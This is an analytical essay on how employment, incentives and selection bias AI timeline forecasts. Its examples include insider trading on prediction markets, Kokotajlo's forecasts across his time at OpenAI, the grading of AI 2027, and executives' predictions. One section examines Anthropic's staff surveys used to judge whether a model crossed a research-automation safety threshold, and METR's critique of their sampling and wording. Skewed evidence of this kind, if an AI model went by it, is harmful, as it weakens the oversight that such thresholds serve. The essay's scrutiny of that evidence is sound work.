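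An approval process can bias published forecasts even if every author is honest. Suppose half of a company's researchers believe an event has a 60% chance and half believe 20%, so the average is 40%. If reviewers approve half of the high forecasts and 90% of the low ones, the average published forecast is about 34%. Comparing each author's public and private forecasts would not reveal this bias, because the two would match.

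US securities law restricts publicity that might stir up demand before a company first sells shares to the public, and the legal protection that listed companies have for forward-looking statements doesn't cover that first offering. Lawyers therefore have reason to discourage forecasts of any kind. If a company's researchers stop talking about early dates in the months before an offering, their silence isn't evidence that they have changed their minds.

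### Unreleased results and betting

Employees may have good reasons for their forecasts that outsiders can't see. One way to check is to see whether outsiders come to agree with them once the model they were testing is released. Suppose that in January a developer's staff give 60% to some result by the end of next year, while outsiders give 40%, and in March the company releases the model. If outsiders move to 60% after trying it, the staff probably had relevant information in January that outsiders lacked, but if outsiders stay at 40%, the gap probably had another cause. The right comparison is between the outsiders' March forecast and the staff's January forecast, because by March the staff will be testing the next model.

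Employees' bets would also show what they believe, but developers restrict betting. OpenAI fired an employee who, according to a senior executive, had used confidential information in connection with prediction markets such as Polymarket, where people bet on future events. Company policy bars staff from using confidential information for personal gain, including in prediction markets (Slashdot, *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, quoting Wired). OpenAI didn't disclose the trades, so they may have had nothing to do with AI capabilities.

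There may have been more such trading. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) reports that Unusual Whales, a financial data firm, counted 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts on events related to OpenAI. In one cluster, 13 new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI announced its web browser. Luck is a poor explanation for 13 new accounts at once, even though anyone who searches thousands of accounts will find some with lucky timing. Nobody has shown that employees owned those accounts. Knowing about a product launch a day early also may not help someone forecast AI in 2035.

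Private information can easily pass for forecasting skill. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with using confidential data to win more than $1.2 million on Polymarket, according to the Associated Press article *Google employee charged with using confidential search data to make $1.2 million* (2026). The bets were on who would top Google's list of search trends for 2025. Prosecutors allege that he first backed the rapper Kendrick Lamar, then placed new bets when internal data showed the singer D4vd in the lead. Someone who saw only the trades could have mistaken him for a superforecaster, because he updated often and was usually right. If the allegations are true, his record doesn't show how well he would forecast without the data.

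Some banks have stricter rules than OpenAI. Reuters' *Wall Street banks rule on staff betting on prediction markets, sources say* describes a Goldman Sachs policy against bets on financial markets and political events that could create a conflict of interest, and limits at Bank of America on contracts about companies and the economy. These rules are easier to enforce than OpenAI's because the bank doesn't have to prove what an employee knew. OpenAI's rule allows bets based on public information, but an employee who won one might have trouble proving that she used only public information. When staff obey either kind of rule, market prices leave out much of what they know.

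Some employees can also bring about what they predict. If an employee decides when a model launches, her forecast of the launch date is a plan, and its accuracy reflects her authority more than her judgement. Developers also grade some of the outcomes being forecast. OpenAI's own risk ratings settled several questions in the 2025 AI forecasting survey, so an employee who knew the raters had an advantage that wouldn't help on other questions.

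### Who joins and who leaves

People who expect AI to transform the world soon have more reason to work on it. Suppose that before anyone changes jobs, future employees of AI developers give an event a 50% chance on average and other researchers give it 30%. A year later, the new employees say 60% and the others say 35%. A survey taken then would find a gap of 25 points, but the change that accompanied the job is only

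(60 − 50) − (35 − 30) = 5 points

The other 20 points were there from the start.

Comparisons of industry and academic researchers therefore can't show how the job affects forecasts, however many people take part. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's comparison of industry staff with other experts has the same weakness, because it began after people had chosen their careers. A better study would ask job applicants for forecasts before the developer decides whom to hire, and again a year later. Comparing applicants who were barely hired with those who barely missed out would remove most of the selection effect, much as a similar comparison did for forecasters near the cutoff for the Good Judgment Project's elite teams.

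Departures also change the average forecast among employees. Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on AGI safety and that about 16 remained by August 2024. He suspected that many had left because, like him, they thought OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. If the 14 who left had put the chance of AGI by some date at 60% and the 16 who stayed had put it at 40%, the group's average would have fallen from 49% to 40% without anybody changing their mind.

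### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic has repeatedly asked its own technical staff whether a new model could do the work of a junior researcher at the company. The answers help it decide whether the model can fully automate that job, a threshold that calls for stricter safeguards. Anthropic reports the answers in its system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks at release.

In May 2025, Anthropic surveyed four people for Claude Opus 4 and reported that none thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher's work. Later that year, it surveyed 18 people for Claude Opus 4.5, recruited mainly from the 30 heaviest users of its programming tool, Claude Code. In February 2026, it surveyed 16 people from a wider range of jobs for Claude Opus 4.6. It surveyed staff again in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, and a forum post, *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*,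 quotes the result.

| Model | People asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4 | None thought it could replace a junior researcher |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | Two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats; none thought it had reached the threshold |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | Two thought it already could replace an entry-level researcher, three thought it probably could within three months and 11 thought this unlikely; after follow-up, Anthropic reported none of 16 |
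| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | One thought it already could replace an entry-level researcher |

These numbers don't form a trend, because both the question and the sample changed. The question in the first two surveys was about the model as it was. In the third, it was whether the model had a better than even chance of replacing an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software.

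The choice of participants visibly affected the estimates. Users of Opus 4.5 estimated on average that it raised their productivity by 220%. The average for the newer Opus 4.6 was 152%, though the median was 100% both times. Anthropic describes the later estimates as more modest than those from surveys of its heaviest users. Neither heavy nor infrequent users are clearly the right people to ask, because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, and infrequent users know less about what the model can do.

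The samples are also tiny. Even if the four people in the first survey had been picked at random, their unanimous "no" would be compatible with up to 53% of the staff thinking "yes" (the upper 95% limit). With no "yes" among 16 people, the limit is 17%. Anthropic's rule for the 2025 surveys was also generous. A result counted as evidence against full automation if fewer than half the participants thought the model could replace a junior researcher and the median productivity boost was below threefold. Eight of 18 people could have said "yes" and the result could still have counted as evidence against full automation.

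The February 2026 follow-up changed the headline figure from five of 16 people to none. Anthropic explains that several of the five had given answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with help. It contacted all five and reports that they either had a different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection.

Clearing up misunderstandings is sensible, but doing so only with people who gave one of the two answers biases the count. Suppose that four of the 16 really believe "yes". One of them misreads the question and answers "no", and two of the other 12 misread it and answer "yes", so the first count is five. If the company questions only those five, it corrects two of the mistakes but misses the other, and the count falls to three. Questioning everyone would have given the correct count of four.

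METR's external review of this evidence, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), adds that one of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person was clearly answering a different question, but METR considered the phrase "none of the participants" inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it. METR had no reason to think anyone had come under strong pressure, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

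METR found larger problems in the survey form. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the result would still have been none out of 16 if all 16 respondents had put the chance at 45%. The survey's title included the safety level at stake, and the table containing the main question covered abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR recommended using neutral wording and a larger sample, and either adding an option for chances below 1% or letting respondents enter any percentage.

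METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that this model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It based this judgment on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of such automation. The survey participants may therefore have been right, even though the survey was weak evidence. Anthropic itself had published the five original answers, and described its case that the model had not crossed the threshold as more tenuous than for any earlier model.

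### Questions about employers and rivals

A survey could separate some of these influences by asking staff at two developers about both companies. The table gives made-up average forecasts that each company's next model will pass some difficult test.

| Forecasters | Company A's model | Company B's model |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at A | 70% | 50% |
| Staff at B | 50% | 70% |
| Outsiders | 45% | 45% |

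Both groups of staff give forecasts 5 points higher than outsiders do about their rival and 25 points higher about their own employer. They have no reason to flatter a competitor and probably know few of its secrets, so the 5 points likely come from their general view of AI, which could reflect skill or enthusiasm. The additional 20 points for their own employer come from private information, loyalty or both.

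Outcomes can show whether the staff's extra confidence comes from loyalty or private information. If outsiders are well calibrated and the extra confidence is only loyalty, events to which staff give 70% and outsiders 45% will happen about 45% of the time. If it is all private information, they will happen about 70% of the time. A frequency of 60% would mean private information justified (60 − 45)/(70 − 45), or 60%, of the gap. Telling 45% from 70% would take about 30 independent questions, and questions about one company's models in one year are far from independent.

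Asking forecasters about bad news as well as good is a quicker way to distinguish loyalty from private information. A loyal employee will overrate her company's chance of passing a test and underrate its chance of a serious security breach. Private information should sometimes make her more worried than outsiders are. If staff are consistently more optimistic than outsiders about their own company on both kinds of question, loyalty is the more likely explanation, unless outsiders consistently underrate that company.

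Asking about the whole field can also expose careless answers. If Ruth gives her employer's model a 70% chance of passing the test this year, she must give at least a 70% chance that at least one company's model will pass. If she says 60%, her answers are inconsistent, and she may have given the first one out of pride.

Employers have a good reason to forbid such surveys, because a sudden jump in their staff's forecasts would reveal test results for unreleased models. Researchers could seal the answers until the company had released those models. The delay would matter little, since researchers have to wait for the outcomes anyway to score the forecasts.

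### The direction of the bias

People often assume that AI developers gain from short timelines, since investors and recruits like to hear that a great success is close. But early dates can also lead to regulation. Suppose an employee believes an event has a 30% chance. Let f be her reward from investors for a higher forecast, and r the cost to her of the regulation that a higher forecast would encourage, both measured like the reward from Daniel's newsletter. Her best report is then

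q = p + (f − r)/2

If f is 0.2 and r is 0.3, she gives a forecast of 40% to investors alone and 15% to legislators alone. She tells an audience of both 25%. If the two rewards were equal, she would give her honest 30%, but only because the rewards cancelled out. The value of r could be negative at a large company that expects new rules to burden smaller rivals more than itself.

Both early and late AGI forecasts can serve an AI developer's interests. Developers care about legislation, and Goldman notes that OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of powerful AI models, in 2024. Yann LeCun, then chief scientist at Meta, which also builds such models, was among the critics who thought AGI was decades away and feared that worry about it would lead to laws that stifle innovation. His long timeline may well have been sincere, but it also suited a company that wanted fewer rules.

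In Anthropic's surveys on whether a model could replace a beginner, "no" was the convenient answer because a "yes" might have meant stricter safeguards. A researcher could compare respondents' answers with what they tell recruits or investors, as Malmendier and Shanthikumar compared stock analysts' recommendations with their earnings forecasts. Someone who tells recruits that a model is nearly a colleague but says in a survey that it can't replace a beginner may be slanting at least one of those statements, if both describe the same model and the same work.

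### The incentives of independent forecasters

Forecasters who work outside AI developers can also have a stake in their forecasts. A charity that tries to prevent AI disasters raises more money when donors think the danger is near. But donors may give up if the charity names a date too early for anything to be done, so the forecast that raises the most money may be one that is near but leaves time to act. Goldman describes critics who complain that organisations with ties to the effective altruism movement often fund work on the risk from AGI. Such funding is evidence of an interest, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are wrong, because donors who sincerely fear AI would naturally fund people who agree with them.

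An independent forecaster may also hope to start a company, but knowing a forecaster's business is not enough to predict which way it biases their forecasts. Someone who plans to sell automation seems to gain from short timelines, yet a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, has put AGI 30 to 40 years away. He may be resisting the incentive, or a long wait for full automation may suit a firm that sells partial automation in the meantime.

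If a forecasting organisation hires only people who expect AGI soon, its forecasts will largely repeat the opinion it started with, and agreement among its researchers will add little evidence. Donors can have the same effect by deciding which organisations survive.

Evaluators such as METR depend on developers for access. METR saw unpublished material for its review and signed a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if none had appeared. Anthropic asked for no redactions and let a critical review appear, which suggests that the veto did little harm in this case. An evaluator that wants to be invited back still has a reason to soften its criticism. METR says it wants to limit developers' control over publication to redactions in future.

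Reputation also gives independent forecasters a reason to shade their forecasts, toward either alarm or doubt. Changing a public position is embarrassing, so a forecaster's old statements can pull her reports away from what she now believes. Suppose two commentators both now believe that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2035, but each reports the midpoint between that belief and their earlier public forecast. The one who built a following by saying 10% will report 30%, and the one who built a following by saying 90% will report 70%. They will appear to disagree by 40 points, even if neither works for an AI company or owns shares in one.

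## AI timeline forecasters who changed employer

Daniel Kokotajlo gave dates for the arrival of advanced AI before he joined OpenAI, while he worked there and after he left. Few other AI forecasters have published numbers across a job change, so his record is a natural candidate for the before-and-after method that researchers use on stock analysts. Readers can see how his dates changed, but they can't yet tell whether the job made him more or less accurate about AGI, because the earliest median he has given for it is 2027.

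### Kokotajlo before, during and after OpenAI

In August 2021, before he worked for an AI developer, Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", an imagined history of AI up to 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who missed the publication date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, helped write Kokotajlo's next scenario, so the praise isn't independent. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo for its policy team after the 2021 piece. The job limited what he could say in public, and the sequel he had promised, about 2027 and beyond, did not appear while he worked there.

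He left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, puts the shares he risked losing at about $2 million. After a public outcry, OpenAI let him keep them. His refusal is good evidence that he cared more about being free to criticise the company than about the money, but it is not evidence of his accuracy. Because he kept the shares, leaving did not by itself remove his financial interest in OpenAI, though it did change his colleagues, his access to unreleased models and his freedom to speak.

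Kokotajlo then founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which AI takes over programming early in 2027 and becomes far more capable than any human by the end of that year.

Most of the medians in the table come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and those for April and November 2026 come from the project's later updates. Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, never worked at OpenAI, so his forecasts serve as a comparison.

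| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's position | Milestone he gave | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's nearest median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Before OpenAI | Machines match human intelligence | About 2070 (inferred) | Unknown |
| Early 2020 | Before OpenAI | Machines match human intelligence | About 2050 (inferred) | Unknown |
| Nov 2020 | Before OpenAI | Point of no return | 2030 | Unknown |
| Aug 2021 | Before OpenAI | AGI | 2029 | 2060 (transformative AI) |
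| Dec 2022 | At OpenAI | AGI | 2027 | 2050 (July 2022) |
| Nov 2023 | At OpenAI | 99% of fully remote jobs automatable | 2027 | 2038 (Jan 2024) |
| Feb 2024 | At OpenAI | AGI | 2027 | 2038 (Jan 2024) |
| Jan 2025 | After OpenAI | AGI | 2027 | 2032 (Dec 2024) |
| Apr 2025 | After OpenAI | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | 2031 (AGI) |
| Aug 2025 | After OpenAI | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 (July 2025) |
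| Jan 2026 | After OpenAI | TED-AI | Dec 2030 | Jan 2035 |
| Apr 2026 | After OpenAI | TED-AI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| Nov 2026 | After OpenAI | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

Some of the movement in the table comes from changes in the milestone. The "point of no return", after which people can no longer change how things turn out, could come before AGI. TED-AI (Top-Expert-Dominating AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, while a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) only has to make human AI researchers unnecessary. SAR should therefore come sooner than TED-AI, so the drop between the last two rows overstates how much the forecasters changed their minds. The project inferred the first two medians from single answers, a 30% chance by 2040 and later a 40% chance by 2040. If the chance were the same every year, those answers would imply medians of about 2061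 and 2047.

The assumptions changed too. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) announced in the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts would now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Some of them already assumed this. Anyone who had previously allowed for a slowdown would now give an earlier date without having learned anything new about AI.

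People also confuse the most likely year with the median. Suppose Ruth gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and 45% later or never. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2030. As Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and 2027 was only the authors' most likely year. Several newspapers later compared 2027 with a new median and so reported a bigger delay than there had been.

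The date of the job change is uncertain. Kokotajlo has written that he joined OpenAI in early 2022 with a median of 2029, but the project's notes on his forecasts date the move to late 2022. If he joined early in the year, he had months of access to OpenAI's work before his median fell to 2027, but if he joined late, the drop coincided with the release of ChatGPT in November. The clearest statement that his median fell to 2027 that year dates from February 2025, so it relies on his memory.

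### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contains predictions for dates that have already passed, so it provides some evidence about accuracy. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) converts each numerical prediction into a pace. If the scenario predicts an event six months after publication and it takes twelve, the pace is 50%. Overall, the project estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65% of the predicted pace. It judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

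The overall figure depends on how one averages. The authors sorted 15 predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 are about computing power, which grew roughly as predicted. If those seven averaged 100%, the other eight must have averaged about 53%. The authors prefer to average by category because they don't think computing power deserves nearly half the weight.

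This choice changes the projected start of the scenario's rapid final phase, which the scenario places about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, 21 months become 32, and the phase would start in December 2027. At 58% it would start in April 2028, and at 84% in May 2027. The authors calculated that slower growth in computing power and research staff would push the 65% date back to mid-2028. That was still earlier than their medians for the full automation of programming, which were 2029 for Kokotajlo and the early 2030s for Lifland.

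Individual grades also depend on judgement. The length of programming task that AI could handle grew at 104% of the predicted pace when measured against a central trajectory from the authors' 2025 model, but at 66% when measured against the graph they had published, which contained an error. They had also lowered their estimate of the starting point for AI's speed-up of research, after METR found in a trial that AI tools had slowed programmers down. Progress during 2025 then only brought the speed-up to where they had thought it already was. AI Futures Project told a reader that this arguably made the grade too harsh.

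By August 2026 the authors put the pace at 70% to 90% and used 75% as a working figure. Faster progress explains only part of the increase, because they had also changed the set of predictions. They dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included one of their worst misses. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, would rise from 72% to 85%, but it reached only 74.5%. They also dropped the late-2025 predictions about computing power, some of which had been on pace. Grades can change quickly even without such revisions. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said that OpenAI's valuation, which they had earlier put at 44% of the predicted pace, was now about on trend.

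The scenario's forecasters also chose what to count and estimated outcomes that companies keep secret, such as the size of the largest training run. They published their estimates and chose the less flattering average as their headline, so there is little sign that they favoured themselves. But an independent grader could reach a very different answer. In November 2026, Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real tasks AI completes inside OpenAI had grown far more slowly since June than the scenario projects. The same month, the forecasters concluded from data on Anthropic that AI's speedup of research there was five months ahead of the scenario. Both could be right, since they looked at different quantities at different companies.

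A good grade would still be hard to interpret as skill. The scenario gives one path without probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. There is also no rival scenario, written on the same day and graded the same way, to show whether just extending existing trends would have done as well.

### Lifland as a comparison

Difference-in-differences takes the change in Kokotajlo's forecast and subtracts the change in Lifland's over the same period. Between 2021 and 2022, when Kokotajlo joined OpenAI, his median moved two years earlier and Lifland's moved ten years earlier:

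(2027 − 2029) − (2050 − 2060) = +8 years

In 2021 Kokotajlo expected AGI in eight years, so his forecast could not have moved ten years earlier. It would therefore be absurd to take the result literally and conclude that joining OpenAI made him expect AGI eight years later than he otherwise would have.

Comparing the time left until AGI in percentage terms avoids this problem but reverses the result. Kokotajlo's expected wait fell from about 7.9 years to 4.6, or 42%, while Lifland's fell from 39 years to 28, or 28%. By this measure, the job seems to have made Kokotajlo expect AGI sooner. But Lifland made his second forecast in July 2022, before ChatGPT, and Kokotajlo made his that December. If Lifland's median moved steadily between July 2022 and January 2024, it was about 2047 in December 2022. His wait would then have fallen by 38%, and the apparent effect of the job almost disappears.

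Between early 2024 and the following winter, a period that spans Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI, his median stayed at 2027 while Lifland's moved from 2038 to 2032. Kokotajlo therefore moved six years later relative to Lifland, and his expected wait shrank by 28%, compared with 48% for Lifland. By both methods, this is what we would expect if OpenAI had been pushing him towards early dates and the pressure ended when he left.

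Lifland's explanation makes this unlikely. He recalls shortening his timelines partly because he was spending time around people with shorter ones, and then because early versions of the team's forecasting model gave earlier dates than he expected. He was working on the scenario with Kokotajlo at the time. If Kokotajlo persuaded him, subtracting Lifland's change would make that influence look like an effect of the job change. Lifland also influenced Kokotajlo, who moved his forecast to 2028 in February 2025 and gave as his main reason an argument that Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, had been developing.

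After that, the two mostly moved together. Over the year to January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved about three and a half years later and Lifland's about two and a half. A new shared model contributed to this. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. The passage of time also contributes. If a forecaster thinks the chance of AGI is the same every year, each year without it moves her median a full year later, even if she hasn't changed her mind. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), both men then moved their TED-AI medians earlier by nearly the same amount, about a year and a half.

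### When everyone moves at once

Other forecasters changed direction at about the same times. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts the medians of 13 named people, the Metaculus community and FutureSearch itself, a company that sells AI forecasting tools. Most of these medians moved to earlier dates between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, several moved later, including those of Kokotajlo, Lifland and Peter Wildeford, and only Benjamin Todd's moved earlier. Every median updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier.

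The chart is good evidence of a common pattern, but it is too imprecise for measuring exact differences. FutureSearch admits that its definition, the automation of most purely cognitive work, only loosely fits what some of the forecasters predicted, and it rounds all the forecasts to four dates. The chart includes only people who published at least two precise forecasts. Someone who reconsidered in March 2026 and kept the same date would not count as having updated.

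Suppose Ruth joins an AI developer in January 2026 with a median forecast of 2033, and in April she says 2031. Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their timelines by a year and a half over those months without changing employer, so the news could explain all but six months of her two-year change. News that affects all forecasters can also hide the effect of a job. If Ruth had joined in January 2025 and still said 2033 a year later, she would seem unaffected. But Kokotajlo and Lifland lengthened their timelines by about three years in that time, so hers would have shortened by that much relative to theirs.

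A larger shock came on 5 November 2026, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of this before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. A forecaster who changed jobs that October would probably have changed their forecast a lot by Christmas, which could be mistaken for an effect of the new job.

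The reaction also suggests how much outsiders had been discounting what insiders told them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, asked why people needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. One answer is that the companies gain more than METR does from appearing to progress quickly. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff had not expected much acceleration either, so they weren't simply confirming their own forecast. But the check was incomplete, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

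Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI until 2021, led safety work at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026, he predicted much faster progress within a year or two (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He was speaking just after METR's report, when forecasters in very different jobs were making similar predictions, so the timing alone doesn't show that his new position influenced his forecast.

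### Other forecasters who moved

Ajeya Cotra has changed her forecast a great deal without changing employer. In 2020, at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, she published her "biological anchors" forecast. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a human, using several comparisons such as the computing capacity of the brain. She then estimated how fast the available computation would grow, counting better algorithms as extra computation. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives her median as 2053. By 2022 she had moved her median to 2040.

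The main error was in one input. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, and later estimates put the figure near 200%. If g is the factor by which effective computation grows each year, then

years until AGI = log(computation needed ÷ computation available) / log g

Suppose the computation needed is ten billion times what is available. If physical computing power grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, the wait is just under 10 years. If efficiency grows by only 30% a year, the wait is about 15 years. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model, so a gap in her research is a much better explanation than deliberate bias. Readers can make this kind of diagnosis only when forecasters publish their inputs as well as a date.

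Cotra later moved to METR. The forecasts she made in January 2026, around the time of the move, concern test scores and particular tasks during that year, so they can't be compared with her earlier median of 2040. Even if she gave a comparable new date, it would be hard to attribute the change to the job, because her median had already moved 13 years in two years at Open Philanthropy. METR's report also changed the forecasts of people who didn't work there, so using them as a comparison group would subtract part of the effect of what she might have learned by joining.

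Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, which launched in April 2025. In FutureSearch's chart, Besiroglu's AI timeline lengthened between 2023 and early 2025, while most others shortened. The dates are rounded, so it is unclear whether he made his second forecast before or after the launch. Even if he made it before, he may already have been planning the company, much as some stock analysts change their forecasts before they change jobs.

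Erdil used to expect AGI to take several decades. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that by November 2026 his median for full automation was 2040. His forecast seems to have moved earlier while he was at Mechanize, but other forecasters were also moving to earlier dates that month. A proper comparison would need a dated forecast of full automation from his years at Epoch AI. He and Besiroglu also changed employers together and presumably influenced each other, so they are closer to one case than two.

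For two other well-known forecasters who changed employer, a forecast is missing from one side of the move. Leopold Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" in 2024, after he had left OpenAI. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* lists this beside other people's medians, but the phrase isn't a probability, and there is no earlier forecast to compare it with. For Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, the only precise forecast is from before the move. In 2021 he gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

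Karnofsky's case could become the most useful. Lifland said that his view in 2021 was roughly the same as Karnofsky's, and only Karnofsky went on to work for an AI developer. If Karnofsky now gave new probabilities for the same three dates, he could be compared with Lifland without the difference in starting points that spoils the comparison between Lifland and Kokotajlo. The comparison still could not separate the effect of private information from the effect of incentives.

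### What so few cases can show

To tell whether a new job made someone more accurate, researchers need resolved forecasts from before and after the move. With the spread assumed for Ruth's change of employer, they would need about 140 independent questions in each period to detect a change of 0.05 in her Brier score relative to other forecasters. Kokotajlo has one scored scenario from before he worked at OpenAI and one from after. Cotra made ten forecasts about particular tasks in 2026 and, according to Planned Obsolescence, had two AI models do much of the scoring.

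Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. If it happens, Kokotajlo will have given that outcome at least 2.5 times the probability Erdil did. If it doesn't, Erdil will have given that outcome at least 1.6 times the probability Kokotajlo did. Either result would be only modest evidence about which of them forecasts better, and neither would show whether working at OpenAI or Mechanize had changed how well they forecast.

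Researchers can study how forecasters' dates change after a job change without waiting for questions to resolve, but they need more people than the 15 entries in FutureSearch's chart. If one person on the chart changed jobs and the job had no effect, that person's date would still have a one in 15 chance of shifting the most, assuming each entry was equally likely to do so. That is about 7%, which misses the usual 5% standard. Combining several people who changed jobs would help only if their job changes were alike, because opposite effects can cancel, as with planned and forced moves on Wall Street. The AI forecasters' job changes differed. Kokotajlo joined a developer and then left it, Cotra went to an evaluator, and Besiroglu and Erdil started a company.

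Kokotajlo's record counts against the simplest explanation for his short timeline, that he got it from OpenAI. His forecast was already 2029 when he joined, and it was still 2027 in January 2025, after he had left. He also didn't keep to the date in *AI 2027* once it became famous, and moved his median to the end of 2030 within a year of publishing it. He shortened his forecast by two years in 2022, and unreleased models, new colleagues and the public release of ChatGPT could each explain the change. His published numbers aren't enough to tell which did.

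## Public predictions by the heads of AI companies

The heads of AI companies have more to gain from a forecast than almost any of their staff, because investors, recruits and legislators act on what they say. The deadlines for some of their best-known predictions have passed, so outsiders can check them. The table covers one prediction each from Anthropic, its head Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk. All four predictions are famous partly because they sounded extreme, so they aren't a fair sample of what executives predict. The table includes delays known by late November 2026.

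| Prediction | Made | Deadline | Delay on a generous reading | Delay on a demanding reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | Little or none | At least 12 months |
| Anthropic: "powerful AI" | March 2025 | Early 2027 | Still open | Still open |
| Altman: AI agents join the workforce | January 2025 | December 2025 | None | At least 10 months |
| Musk: AI smarter than any human | Late 2024 | December 2025 | 9 to 11 months | At least 11 months |

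### Ninety per cent of code

On 10 March 2025, Amodei said that in "three to six months" AI would be writing "90 percent of the code". He hedged his next prediction, saying that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it (transcript, Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). No outcome could prove the hedged claim wrong, so only the 90% claim can be graded.

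He didn't say whose code he meant, but if he meant everybody's, he was badly wrong. Fortune (2026) cites a study in *Science* that found AI had written about 29% of US Python functions on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. In September 2026, a year after the deadline, AI agents started over 40% of the proposed code changes on GitHub, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU cores*. Google put AI's share of its own new code at 75% in April 2026, but EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that nobody has measured the share across the industry.

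A more charitable reading is that he meant Anthropic's code. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (October 2025), AI risk researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated, partly from private conversations with Anthropic staff, that AI wrote about half of the lines the company merged into its shared code. A minority of teams had reached 90%. AI's share of all useful code, including scripts that someone runs once and throws away, was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

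In January 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson put the company-wide share of code written by AI between 70% and 90%, according to Fortune. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a share of more than 80% of merged code for May 2026. If Anthropic would have announced reaching 90%, Amodei's prediction for merged code missed by at least eight months, counting from the end of his range. The actual wait was at least 14 months, compared with 4.5 months at the middle of his range.

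The remaining gap is wider than it looks. When AI writes 50% of the code, it writes one line for every human line. At 80% it writes four, and at 90% it writes nine. The share can also rise because AI produces many lines that nobody would have bothered to write before. Greenblatt guessed that engineers at a company with 90% AI-written code would be less than twice as productive as without AI.

Amodei gave no probability, so Greenblatt inferred one. If Amodei's median was 4.5 months, he may have thought that success within six months was about 65% likely, which leaves 35% for what happened. A rival who gave failure a 75% chance would have gained

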